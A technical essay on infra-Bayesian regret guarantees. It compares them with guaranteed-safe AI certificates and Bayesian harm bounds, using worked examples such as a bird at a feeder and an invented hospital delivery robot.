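A forecast alone doesn't determine which action to take. If the bird always steps on the lever with the best forecast, it may never discover that another one is much better. Appel and Kosoy's decision rule, called Estimations to Decisions, balances using the best forecast against trying other levers to learn more. It adapts a method from the classical theory in Foster, Golowich and Han's *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023), which assumes realizability.

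For example, suppose the forecast gives lever 1 a 0.5 chance of releasing a seed and lever 2 a 0.3 chance. Law A puts lever 1 at 0.5 or more and leaves lever 2 open. Law B puts lever 2 at 0.8 or more and leaves lever 1 open. If law B is true, a bird that stays on lever 1 falls short by 0.3 seeds per round and learns nothing about its mistake. If the forecast is right, the bird gets 0.2 fewer seeds on average each time it visits lever 2 instead of lever 1, but it also gains evidence about law B. The squared distance between law B and the forecast on lever 2 is about 0.136.

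The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how well an agent can resolve this kind of conflict. For a forecast $\widehat{M}$ and a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, it is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\widehat{M}) = \min_{p}\,\max_{w}\left\{\sum_{M} w(M)\Big(V_M - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\widehat{M}}(a)\big]\Big) \;:\; \sum_{M} w(M)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\widehat{M}(a)\to M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

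Here $p$ gives the probability that the agent chooses each action, and $f^{\widehat{M}}(a)$ is the forecast reward. The weights $w(M)$ on the laws are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. $D^2(\widehat{M}(a)\to M(a))$ is the squared distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in $M(a)$, which is zero if the forecast lies in that set. The agent chooses $p$ to keep its shortfall small. The weights are then chosen to make the shortfall as large as possible, subject to a limit on how far the weighted laws differ from the forecast on the actions the agent takes. So a law can add much to the shortfall only if those actions give the agent little chance to detect that the law is wrong.

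In the example, let $q$ be the probability that the bird steps on lever 2. These tests cost $0.2q$ seeds per round according to the forecast. The weight on law B can be at most $\varepsilon^2/(0.136q)$, and it adds 0.3 times that weight to the shortfall. The total is

$$0.2q + \frac{0.3\,\varepsilon^2}{0.136\,q},$$

which is lowest when $q$ is about $3.3\varepsilon$, and its value there is about $1.33\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.004$, the bird should therefore step on lever 2 in about 1.3% of the rounds, and the coefficient is about 0.005.

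"Fuzzy" refers to the partial weights. In Foster and colleagues' version, a law counts fully if it is close enough to the forecast and not at all otherwise. Appel and Kosoy could not prove a regret guarantee for laws beyond such a cutoff, so they let a law at twice the permitted squared distance count with half the weight. They also changed the measure of distance, because the classical theory compares two distributions, while a law is a set of distributions. Their measure depends on whether the forecast lies inside that set or close to it.

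The coefficient of the whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$, is its value for the least favourable forecast.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 combines the estimator and the decision rule. For every law $M$ in the hypothesis class,

$$\mathrm{REG}(\mathrm{E2D}, M, T) \le 2T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

E2D stands for the algorithm, Estimations to Decisions. The other symbols describe the quality of the forecasts:

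- $\beta$ is a cap on the total squared distance between the forecasts and the credal sets of a true law, where each action counts according to the probability that the agent takes it.
- $\alpha$ is a cap on the total amount by which the forecast rewards exceed the expected rewards in the real environment.
- $\delta$ is the highest probability with which either cap may fail.

The proof splits the shortfall in each round into two gaps. The first, between the forecast reward and the real expected reward, adds up to at most $\alpha$ over all rounds. The second is between the true law's maximin value and the forecast reward. If the law's squared distance from the forecast is within $\varepsilon^2$, the coefficient caps this gap directly. If the squared distance is five times as large, the law can have a weight of only one fifth, so the cap is five times the coefficient. The number of such rounds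 is limited because the squared distances add up to at most $\beta = T\varepsilon^2$. The excess therefore adds at most $T$ times the coefficient, which is why the formula has $2T$ instead of $T$. Each cap may also fail with probability $\delta$, and the agent can lose at most 1 per round, which gives the term $2T\delta$.

Theorem 2 supplies the caps for the market, if the numbers of laws and possible observations are finite:

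$$\beta \le \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad \alpha \le \sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2} + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of laws. Both formulas follow from the limits on wealth. The pessimistic bettor begins with about half the wealth, and the laws share the rest equally, so each starts with $1/(2|\mathcal{H}|)$. The account of a true law can grow by a factor of at most $2|\mathcal{H}|$ before it holds everything, and $\beta$ is the logarithm of that factor plus an allowance for luck, $\ln(1/\delta)$. The pessimistic bettor's account can only double, which limits the overestimates to $2\sqrt{T\ln 2}$ before a similar allowance.

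With a million rounds, 1,000 laws and $\delta = 0.001$, $\beta$ is about 14.5, $\alpha$ is about 5,400 and $2T\delta$ is 2,000. Without the decision term, the bound therefore allows a total shortfall of about 7,400, or 0.0074 per round. The decision term depends on the problem. With $\varepsilon = \sqrt{14.5/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0038$, a class whose coefficient is $1.33\varepsilon$, as in the two-lever example, would add about 0.010 per round. If some true law guarantees 0.7 per round, the agent's expected average is then at least about 0.68. Over only 10,000 rounds, the same calculation allows a shortfall of about 0.16 per round, a much weaker guarantee.

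The designers choose $\delta$. The bound already includes the regret that failure could add, so $\delta$ is not an additional risk they have to accept. In this example, lowering $\delta$ to 0.0001 reduces $\alpha + 2T\delta$ from 7,400 to about 6,200.

Adding laws to the class makes estimation only a little harder. With a million laws instead of 1,000, $\beta$ rises from 14.5 to 21.4, and $\alpha$ doesn't change. But a larger class can have a higher decision-estimation coefficient, and the algorithm needs more computing time for it.

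Many natural classes are infinite, since a law may contain a parameter that can take any value in a range. For these classes, Appel and Kosoy select a finite grid of laws and slightly widen the credal sets of each one, so that every law in the class lies inside a widened law. The market then runs on the widened laws. This method would not work with a grid of exact probabilistic models, because widening an exact model turns it into a set.

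### Traffic lights and robust decision processes

Kosoy's thesis gives a simple example where partial laws help. A city sets the timing of the traffic lights at two intersections each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected traffic on the crossing road is constant but unknown, and so is the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema. How the residents divide their trips between the two may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A law can specify the total without specifying this split. The hindsight approach to bandits requires rewards to vary regularly with the action. That might not hold here, because drivers could abruptly change their habits when a red light lasts a little longer.

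This is an example of a robust linear bandit, in which linear equations define the credal sets and the unknown parameters enter those equations linearly. Kosoy proved a regret bound of

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(Z^2\Big(\frac{1}{\text{sine}}+1\Big)R\sqrt{WT}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $Z$ is the dimension of the space of laws, and $W$ is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. $R$ measures how sensitive the problem is to small errors, and the sine relates to the angle at which the credal sets meet the boundary of the space of distributions. Appel and Kosoy replaced $Z^2$ with $Z$, which makes the bound ten times smaller when $Z$ is 10. Neither bound depends on the number of possible actions. In a closely related linear setting, Kosoy and Pathak show that no learner can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$, because ordinary linear bandits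 are a special case and already require it.

The laws are equations, which can let an agent learn much faster than inequalities would. Suppose an agent has to find a hidden direction in an 11-dimensional space, and the reward is *at least* the cosine of the angle between its choice and the target. An environment can give a reward of exactly 0.99 for every choice that isn't very close to the target, so the agent learns nothing about where to look and may need billions of attempts to gain the last 0.01. If the reward always *equals* the cosine, the agent can calculate the target from 11 well-chosen attempts.

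The other application is to robust Markov decision processes, the kind of model that the reactor's verifier used, with a credal set for each state and action. This time, however, the agent doesn't know the credal sets and has to learn from experience. It acts for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Such a process is equivalent to a game against an opponent who picks a distribution from each set, so the earlier work of Tian and colleagues applies to it. They obtained the bound

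$$\tilde{O}(H^2 S^{1/3} A^{1/3} T^{2/3}),$$

which was the first to grow more slowly than $T$ for players who can't see their opponents' actions. It also doesn't depend on how many actions the opponents have. Appel and Kosoy's bound is

$$\tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A T}\big).$$

Tian and colleagues allow up to 1 unit of reward per step, whereas Appel and Kosoy roughly limit the total for an episode to 1, which accounts for one factor of $H$ in the difference between the bounds. The real improvement is from $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{1/2}$, but the new bound grows faster with the number of states. If the hidden factors were the same, the new bound would be better only after about $S^7A$ episodes, or 50 million for 10 states and 5 actions. The older algorithm is also efficient to compute, unlike the newer one.

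The proof of the newer bound uses the fact that laws can be partial. The full class of robust processes is too large for the estimator, so Appel and Kosoy use much simpler laws. In each state and at each step, a simple law recommends one action, places a single inequality on what follows that action, and does not constrain what follows any other action. Each law in the full class has a simple counterpart that is true whenever the original is, and low regret on the simple law implies low regret on the original. The agent can therefore ignore most of the original law's content without losing the guarantee.

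### What is learnable, and how fast

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret for every law in the class below a constant times $T^p$, for some power $p$ less than 1. This is slightly stricter than requiring the average regret to shrink to zero. A regret of $T/\ln T$ would meet the looser requirement, but it eventually exceeds any constant times $T^p$ for every $p$ less than 1.

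The decision-estimation coefficient almost completely determines which classes are learnable in this sense. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and if there is an estimator whose errors grow slowly enough, then Estimations to Decisions achieves a power below 1. For finite sets of laws and observations, the market is such an estimator. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, as $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ does, no algorithm can succeed. This is what the paper means by characterising power-law learnability. The result separates the classes with a power below 1 from those without, but it doesn't determine the best power. Ignoring the cost of estimation, the bounds compare as follows:

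| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret that the algorithm achieves | Regret that no algorithm can beat |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | The theorem gives no bound |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

The difference matters in practice. Over a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is an average of about 0.03 per round, and $T^{1/2}$ is 0.001.

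To prove a lower bound, one constructs environments that call for different actions but are too similar for an agent to tell apart in $T$ rounds. In the classical setting, Foster and colleagues can do this at a distance $\varepsilon$ of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their algorithm works at the same scale, so their upper and lower bounds nearly match, differing only because of estimation error. Appel and Kosoy's proof needs environments that are much closer together, because it has to keep two sources of error small compared with the coefficient. When the coefficient shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, for example, the distance is about $1/T$. The coefficient is smaller at that distance, and so is the lower bound. It remains open whether a better proof or a better algorithm would close the gap.

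### Does the agent plan only for the worst case?

An infra-Bayesian agent values each action by its worst case, but it applies the worst case only within a law. This keeps it from acting like a person who never leaves the house because a car might hit them. If the hypothesis class includes a law that puts the chance of an accident below one in a million, and this law is true, the agent's reward has to approach what that law guarantees, so the agent can't stay at home if going out is worth more. The agent has many such laws and a prior over them. In the market, this prior is each law's initial share of the wealth. The agent is pessimistic only about the part of the world that none of its laws can predict.

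The forecasts don't assume a hostile world either. A reader of the announcement of Appel and Kosoy's paper thought they did, and gave the example of a trading firm that predicts as if everything it can't see is working against it. The reply was that the pessimistic bettor only keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic about the *true* environment. If that environment is generous, the market loses nothing by forecasting so.

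An agent can also earn more than a law guarantees. At the feeder, the law for lever 1 guarantees only 0.4 seeds per round, but a bird that steps on it averages 0.6 if the real chance of a seed is 0.6. Tian and colleagues note that their algorithm performs much better than its bound when the opponent plays badly.

But the guarantee doesn't require the agent to find every such opportunity. Suppose lever 3 always releases a seed, but none of the true laws in the class restricts what it does. A bird that stays on lever 1 and averages 0.4 seeds per round has no regret with respect to the law for lever 1, even though it could have had a seed every round.

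## A delivery robot under both guarantees

The two bounds are easier to compare using a single case with simple numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues list a household robot that brings people things and moves safely around them as a possible use of guaranteed-safe AI, but they give no figures for it. The robot in this section and all its numbers are invented.

The robot carries parcels across a hospital. On each run it must take either route A, a short cut through a busy corridor, or route B, a quiet detour with doors that are often locked. A run ends in a delivery, a collision, or a failed delivery without a collision. Staff repair any damage before the next run. The engineers have set these limits:

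| Route | Lowest probability of a delivery | Highest probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.0001 |

The limits hold on every run, whatever happened on earlier ones. The probabilities can vary within these limits, for example with the crowds in the corridor. The table therefore defines a credal set for each route. A verifier can use the table as its world model, and an infra-Bayesian learner can use it as one of its candidate laws.

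### The certificate

The hospital's safety specification is "at most a 10% chance of any collision in 1,000 runs". The verifier computes the worst case as it did for the reactor, but the sum is simpler because every run starts afresh. A run on route B avoids a collision with a probability of at least 0.9999, so 1,000 runs all do so with a probability of at least

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

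A robot that always takes B therefore has at worst a 9.5% chance of a collision, so it passes. A robot that always takes A fails, because the same calculation gives a worst-case chance of avoiding collisions of only $0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135$, which means an 86.5% chance of a collision.

If 0.0001 were only each run's overall chance of a collision, rather than a limit that holds after any history, B's worst case would be exactly 10%, the highest value that still passes.

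The robot can take route A at most twice in 1,000 runs. Two runs on A and 998 on B have a worst case of 9.9%, and a third run on A raises that to just above 10%. As with the reactor, the engineers could therefore certify any AI by placing it behind a gate. Here, the gate would force the robot to take B after two runs on A.

The certificate covers only the first 1,000 runs. A robot that always takes route B stays within the 10% limit for 1,053 runs, but over 10,000 runs its worst case is 63%. The certificate also does not guarantee many deliveries, since a robot on route B may fail to deliver three parcels in ten.

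### Rewarding deliveries alone

Suppose the robot learns from experience, with a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. Under the law in the table, the worst-case expected reward per run is 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B. The law's maximin value is therefore 0.9, and this reward leads the learner to choose A, the riskier route.

If both routes deliver at their lowest rates, each run on B yields an average of 0.2 fewer deliveries than the benchmark, so low regret requires the share of runs on B to shrink towards zero. A robot that always takes A meets the regret bound, but it may have an 86.5% chance of a collision in every 1,000 runs. No policy can satisfy both guarantees in the long run with these rewards, because the certificate allows A on only two runs in 1,000, while low regret requires it on nearly all of them.

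The theorem still holds. The designers chose a reward that counts a collision only if it causes a missed delivery, so the bound limits missed deliveries.

### Penalising collisions

The obvious repair is to make a collision much worse than a failed delivery. Appel and Kosoy require rewards between 0 and 1, so let a collision score 0, a failed delivery 0.999 and a delivery 1. A collision is now as bad as 1,000 missed deliveries. The worst case on each route combines the most collisions with the fewest deliveries:

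- Route A: $0.9 \times 1 + 0.098 \times 0.999 + 0.002 \times 0 \approx 0.9979$
- Route B: $0.7 \times 1 + 0.2999 \times 0.999 + 0.0001 \times 0 \approx 0.9996$

Route B scores about 0.0017 higher per run. Avoiding 0.0019 collisions adds about 0.0019, and losing 0.2 deliveries subtracts only 0.0002. B would stay ahead as long as the designers counted a collision as worse than about 106 missed deliveries.

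The robot now satisfies both guarantees by always taking B. A robot that always takes A falls short of the benchmark by 0.0017 per run in the worst case, so the regret bound rules it out only once the average shortfall the bound allows is less than 0.0017.

Theorem 1 adds up three terms. The decision term can't be negative, so the other two, $\alpha + 2T\delta$, give the least that the bound could allow. With the constants from Theorem 2, they come to

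$$\frac{2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{T}}+2\delta$$

per run. If the designers choose the best $\delta$ for each number of runs, the results are:

| Runs | Average shortfall from these two terms | Expected collisions if the robot always takes A and has the highest collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.166 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0062 | 2,000 |
| 14,500,000 | 0.0017 | 29,000 |

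So the bound rules out always taking A only after about 14.5 million runs. With the earlier scoring, where the gap between the routes was 0.2, the same two terms fell below the gap after about 670 runs.

A harsher penalty for collisions would barely help. Rewards must stay between 0 and 1, so a rare harm has little effect on the average, however bad it is compared with other outcomes. Raising the penalty can only bring the scores for a successful and a failed delivery closer together. Even if those scores were equal, the gap in average reward would be 0.0019, the difference between the two collision rates, and the wait would still be about 11.5 million runs.

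### What the 14.5 million runs mean

The theorem allows for the possibility that the robot will keep colliding for 14.5 million runs, but does not predict it. An algorithm can do much better than its proved bound, and a different proof can give a better bound for the same problem.

Other algorithms already have better bounds here. Kosoy and Pathak point out that with finitely many options, a learner can treat this kind of problem as an ordinary adversarial bandit and use the standard algorithm Exp3. Exp3 chooses at random, with odds that shift towards the options that have given high rewards. Its regret bound uses the stricter hindsight benchmark, so it also holds for the maximin value. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a bound of $\sqrt{2nK\ln K}$ for $n$ rounds and $K$ options. For two routes, the bound on average regret per run falls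 below 0.0017 after about 960,000 runs.

Even that bound does not shrink when things rarely go wrong. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies bounds that depend mainly on the total loss of the best option instead of the number of rounds. If loss means how far the reward falls short of 1, route B's average loss is at most about 0.0004 per run. The main term of such a bound would then be roughly 50 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

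A bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs works poorly when the gap is this small. The one Kosoy quotes for options with fixed probabilities is inversely proportional to the gap, so it would rule out always taking A only after about 49 million runs.

The designers could also treat 1,000 runs on one route as a single round, with a reward of 1 if there is no collision and 0 otherwise. The worst-case values are then 0.905 for B and 0.135 for A. The two terms fall below this much larger gap after 37 rounds, or 37,000 runs. This reward comes directly from the safety specification, but it ignores deliveries, so the designers would have to add deliveries back with a small weight.

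Aryal and colleagues ran the only experiment that tests an infra-Bayesian agent on a similar choice, and it gives some idea of how such an agent behaves in practice. The agent chose between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the option with the higher probability also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. When 99% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophic loss in 4% of its trials. A Bayesian agent whose prior matched the 99% figure did equally well, while one whose prior put it at 1% had a catastrophic loss in 65% of its trials. But when 99% of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

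That agent could be cautious from the start because its designers had included the trap among its hypotheses. The delivery robot would have a similar advantage if A were the more dangerous route under all its laws. If it had to find this out for itself, then even at the highest collision rate it would need about 1,500 runs on A to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

### When the collision rate is wrong

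Suppose that the engineers have made a mistake and the true probability of a collision on route B is 0.003 per run, 30 times the limit in their table. The verifier has no way of knowing this. Its certificate still gives 9.5% as the worst case for a robot that always takes B, and the proof is still valid for the model. In the hospital, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 runs is

$$1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 0.95.$$

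An allowance for model error would have kept the hospital from false confidence, but it would not have prevented collisions. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0029, the difference between the true rate and the limit, the bound on the risk over 1,000 runs exceeds 100%, so the engineers would have known that they had no guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should carry monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation and trigger a backup action if an assumption fails. A monitor on the robot that only counted collisions could not raise the alarm until after a collision, which is the event the specification was meant to limit. The first collision comes after 333 runs on average. A monitor that tracked near misses might give a warning in time, if near misses became more common along with collisions.

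Whether the learner's regret guarantee holds depends on its hypothesis class. If every law in the class limits collisions on B to 0.0001, none of them is true and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the class also contains a law that keeps the limits for A and either allows a collision rate of 0.003 on B or leaves B entirely open, that law is true and the guarantee holds, even if the designers didn't guess the real rate.

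The guarantee is weaker than the one they thought they had, because the benchmark falls from 0.9996 to 0.9979, the worst-case value of A. With a collision rate of 0.003 and the lowest delivery rate, B is worth only 0.9967, so the learner should now move to A. Always taking B would again violate the bound only after many runs, about 30 million, when the bound's two terms fall below the 0.0012 gap between A and B. Over the first million runs, a robot could always take B, have about 3,000 collisions, and still satisfy the bound.

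Learning doesn't bring the robot back within the specification either. Once it has settled on A, it may have two collisions per 1,000 runs, so the worst-case chance of at least one is 86.5% again. With the true rates, neither route, nor any mix of them, would keep the risk over 1,000 runs below 10%. The designers could add a third option, staying in the depot, which scores 0.999 on every run. That is higher than the worst-case expected score of either route now, so a learner with low regret would eventually stop making deliveries, but only after the collisions it had while learning.

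If the model is right, the certificate limits the chance of any collision over 1,000 runs. The regret bound limits only the average shortfall over a long period, and the number of collisions it permits depends on how the designers score them and how long the robot operates.

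## When the assumed model of the world is false or incomplete

The false collision rate in the hospital undermined both guarantees because each relies on an assumption about the real world that can't be proved. A certificate needs its world model to cover every relevant effect, while a regret bound needs only one of its laws to be true.

Designers can easily satisfy the learner's assumption by including the law that permits everything, since no environment can violate it. But they gain almost nothing by doing so, because that law's maximin value is zero. Every bird at the feeder meets that benchmark, including one that always picks the worst lever.

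The counterpart to this law in guaranteed-safe AI is a world model in which any state can follow any action. Such a model is never wrong, but under it the worst-case risk of a rupture or a collision is 100%. In both programmes, looser assumptions about the world are more likely to be true but support weaker guarantees.

Before engineers switch the reactor on, they must choose between trusting the narrow model, with its risk of 1.1%, and the wide one, with 2.2%. An infra-Bayesian learner doesn't have to choose, because its class can include both narrow and wide laws, and its bound applies to the best one that is true.

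### Covering what nobody can predict

Dalrymple and colleagues leave human behaviour open by using nondeterminism, a concept from automata theory. The model includes a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. Such a model can be crude and still support a valid proof. They point out that a model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

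Suppose the model lets people in a hospital corridor move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and a delivery robot takes half a second to stop. A person can cover at most 1 metre in that time. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1 metre plus its own stopping distance, the verifier can prove that the robot will stop before anyone touches it. The proof doesn't depend on why people move. But if the model must also allow for people who run at 5 metres per second, the 1-metre allowance grows to 2.5 metres, and in a busy corridor the robot may hardly move at all.

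A model that is wide enough to be useful may still be wrong, which is why the self-driving car needs its monitors. The car can't just switch itself off when an assumption fails, because a moving car without a controller is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give it a backup system with a smaller safety specification and a world model that assumes less. For instance, the main certificate might guarantee that the car will obey the rules of the road in ordinary traffic, while the backup's might guarantee a safe stop, assuming only that the brakes and steering work. Similarly, when a learner has narrow and wide laws, a weaker assumption still supports a smaller guarantee after a stronger one has failed. But a monitor can only check assumptions that somebody has written down and that the sensors can observe.

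Engineers who don't know which model is right can also verify the system against a probability distribution over models. The obvious method is to average the risks, weighted by each model's probability. If one model has a 99% probability and a risk of 0.1%, and another has a 1% probability and a risk of 50%, the average is about 0.6%, but the risk is actually 50% if the second model is right.

### Bounding harm with a posterior over theories

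*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the most cautious theory that is still plausible instead of the average. Its illustration is a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of harm is always a safe bound, but using it lets the least plausible member veto everything. The remedy is to ignore members whose theories fit the evidence badly enough.

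In the mathematical version, a theory is a complete probabilistic description of how the observations arise, together with a probability of harm for each action. Its posterior is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to one. For a cut-off $\alpha$, a theory stays on the list of candidates $C_\alpha$ if it holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable theories. Write $h_\tau(x)$ for the probability of harm that theory $\tau$ gives to action $x$, and $\tau^*$ for the true theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following then holds at all times and for every action:

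$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le \max_{\tau\in C_\alpha} h_\tau(x), \qquad \text{provided that } \alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory.

For example, suppose there are four theories with equal priors, and after some observations they stand as follows:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.5% |
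| 3 | 0.049 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 50% |

If $\delta$ is 0.05, the cut-off has to be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. A cut-off of 0.01 removes only the fourth theory, so the bound on harm is 2%. The average would have been 0.34%. The bound works because the data come from the true theory, so the chance that its posterior *ever* falls below a fraction $\delta$ of its prior is at most $\delta$. The true theory therefore stays on the list permanently with a probability of at least 95%.

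The proposal assumes realizability through its condition on $\alpha$, which no cut-off satisfies if the true theory has no prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can then go wrong, using a predictor that has only two theories of a coin. Suppose one theory puts the chance of heads at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, while the coin is really fair. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by four, and every tail divides them by four, so a lead of only five heads makes the odds 1,024 to 1. The lead never settles, so the predictor keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and in the other. If heads means harm, it will put the risk at 20% about half the time, when the real risk is 50%. The law "the chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8" is true of this coin, so its worst case of 80% is always a valid bound.

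Even when the class contains the true theory, the guarantee can make an agent too cautious. With 1,000 equally likely theories and the same $\delta$, the cut-off has to be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of one in 20,000 can still block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a game with ten options and 1,024 theories about the rewards, in which a reward that was too high caused an explosion and ended the game. With a cut-off near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a cut-off near one, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. A 95% guarantee in this game would need a cut-off of about 0.00005 or less, which is at the overcautious end. The limit also applies to each action separately, so a game of 25 actions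 with a 10% risk each would have a 93% chance of ending in an explosion.

One open problem they list is that a complete theory of the evidence will usually be too large to compute with. They would like bounds that need only partial explanations, such as the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. These bounds would also not require prior weight on a single model that is right about everything. Infra-Bayesian laws are partial explanations of this kind, but Appel and Kosoy's theorems use them to bound regret, not the probability of harm.

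Later work from LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, keeps the assumption. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to train a neural network to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. A guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the predicted odds of harm by too much. Their theorem is about the training process:

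$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. In practice nobody can compute either number directly, as the paper acknowledges. The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by accident.

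The paper assumes that at least one of its causal models is correct and that the prior gives every model some weight. It notes that the models are programs of unlimited length, which can express every known scientific theory, and this makes the assumption more plausible. But no computer can calculate the exact posterior over such a class, so Appel and Kosoy's objection to very large classes becomes a doubt about how well the network approximates that posterior. The inequality also measures harm by the posterior's own predictions, so it would hold even if those predictions were wrong about the world. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

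### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too chaotic and complex to model accurately enough. They answer that the verifier can account for the model's uncertainty, so that an uncertain model produces a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world where such plans succeed must be one that somebody can model. Finally, they say the objection applies to every safety strategy, because all of them depend on beliefs about the world that might be wrong. If nobody can model the world well enough to verify that a system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure that it does.

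The argument about reliable plans is weaker than it looks. A planner can keep to the parts of the world it predicts well and ignore any side effect that doesn't interfere with the plan, but a verifier has to cover the side effects too. Even if the AI has an accurate model, people may not be able to read it.

Every strategy needs assumptions, as the last argument holds, but some need weaker ones than others. A regret bound requires only that one of the learner's laws be true, and that law may describe only a small part of the world. A certificate can rest on assumptions almost as weak if its model specifies what it leaves open and the verifier assumes the worst about those parts. The certificate is unsound if the model wrongly excludes a possible effect, such as a package registry sending requests to other servers. A law that wrongly excludes something is also false, but the learner may have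 another law that is true.

### A predictable sequence outside the class

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi, a mathematician whom Kosoy mentored, worked through several examples to see how much a partial law protects an agent in a world it can't fully describe.

In a version with illustrative losses, an agent chooses at each step between an action with no loss and a wasteful one with a loss of 1. It then sees a bit, and a bit of 1 adds a loss of 10. Its choices don't affect the bits, so it should always take the action with no loss.

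Suppose a classical learner's class contains every world in which a finite-state machine, possibly with some randomness, produces the bits. In the real world, the bit is 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and 0 elsewhere, so the first nine bits are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. No finite-state machine can produce this sequence forever. The learner could therefore take the wasteful action until the bits first differ from the sequence, and the free action from then on. In every world in its class, the bits eventually differ, so its average regret shrinks to zero. In the real world they never do, so the learner wastes 1 at every step forever.

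Matolcsi thinks his example is contrived, since it's hard to see why anyone would end up with an agent like that. But a guarantee has to hold for every agent that meets its conditions, and low regret on the class doesn't rule this one out. A bigger class would only move the problem to another sequence. That sequence can even follow a simple rule that occurs naturally in the real environment but is missing from the class.

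An infra-Bayesian learner could use the law "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the others can be anything". This law is true, because no multiple of 4 or 9 is square-free, and a finite machine can express it. Two-thirds of all positions are multiples of neither number, so the benchmark, the worst-case loss from the bits, is 6.67 per step. About 60.8% of numbers are square-free, so the actual loss from the bits is 6.08 per step. An agent that always took the wasteful action would lose 7.08 per step, which is more than the benchmark, so an agent with low regret cannot do this.

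It doesn't rule out all waste, though. An agent that took the wasteful action in half of the steps would pay 6.58 and still meet the benchmark. How much waste the guarantee allows in the long run depends on how much of the pattern the law captures:

| Bits that the law fixes at 0 | Worst-case cost of the bits per step | Highest share of wasteful actions allowed | Steps before the law repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
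| None | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Every 4th | 7.50 | 100% | 4 |
| Every 4th and 9th | 6.67 | 59% | 36 |
| Every 4th, 9th and 25th | 6.40 | 32% | 900 |
| Every 4th, 9th, 25th and 49th | 6.27 | 19% | 44,100 |

The first two laws are also true but give no protection. The last gives a lot, but it needs a machine that can keep count over 44,100 steps. So a partial law can replace the full truth if it accounts for most of what goes well.

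### Good luck that no law explains

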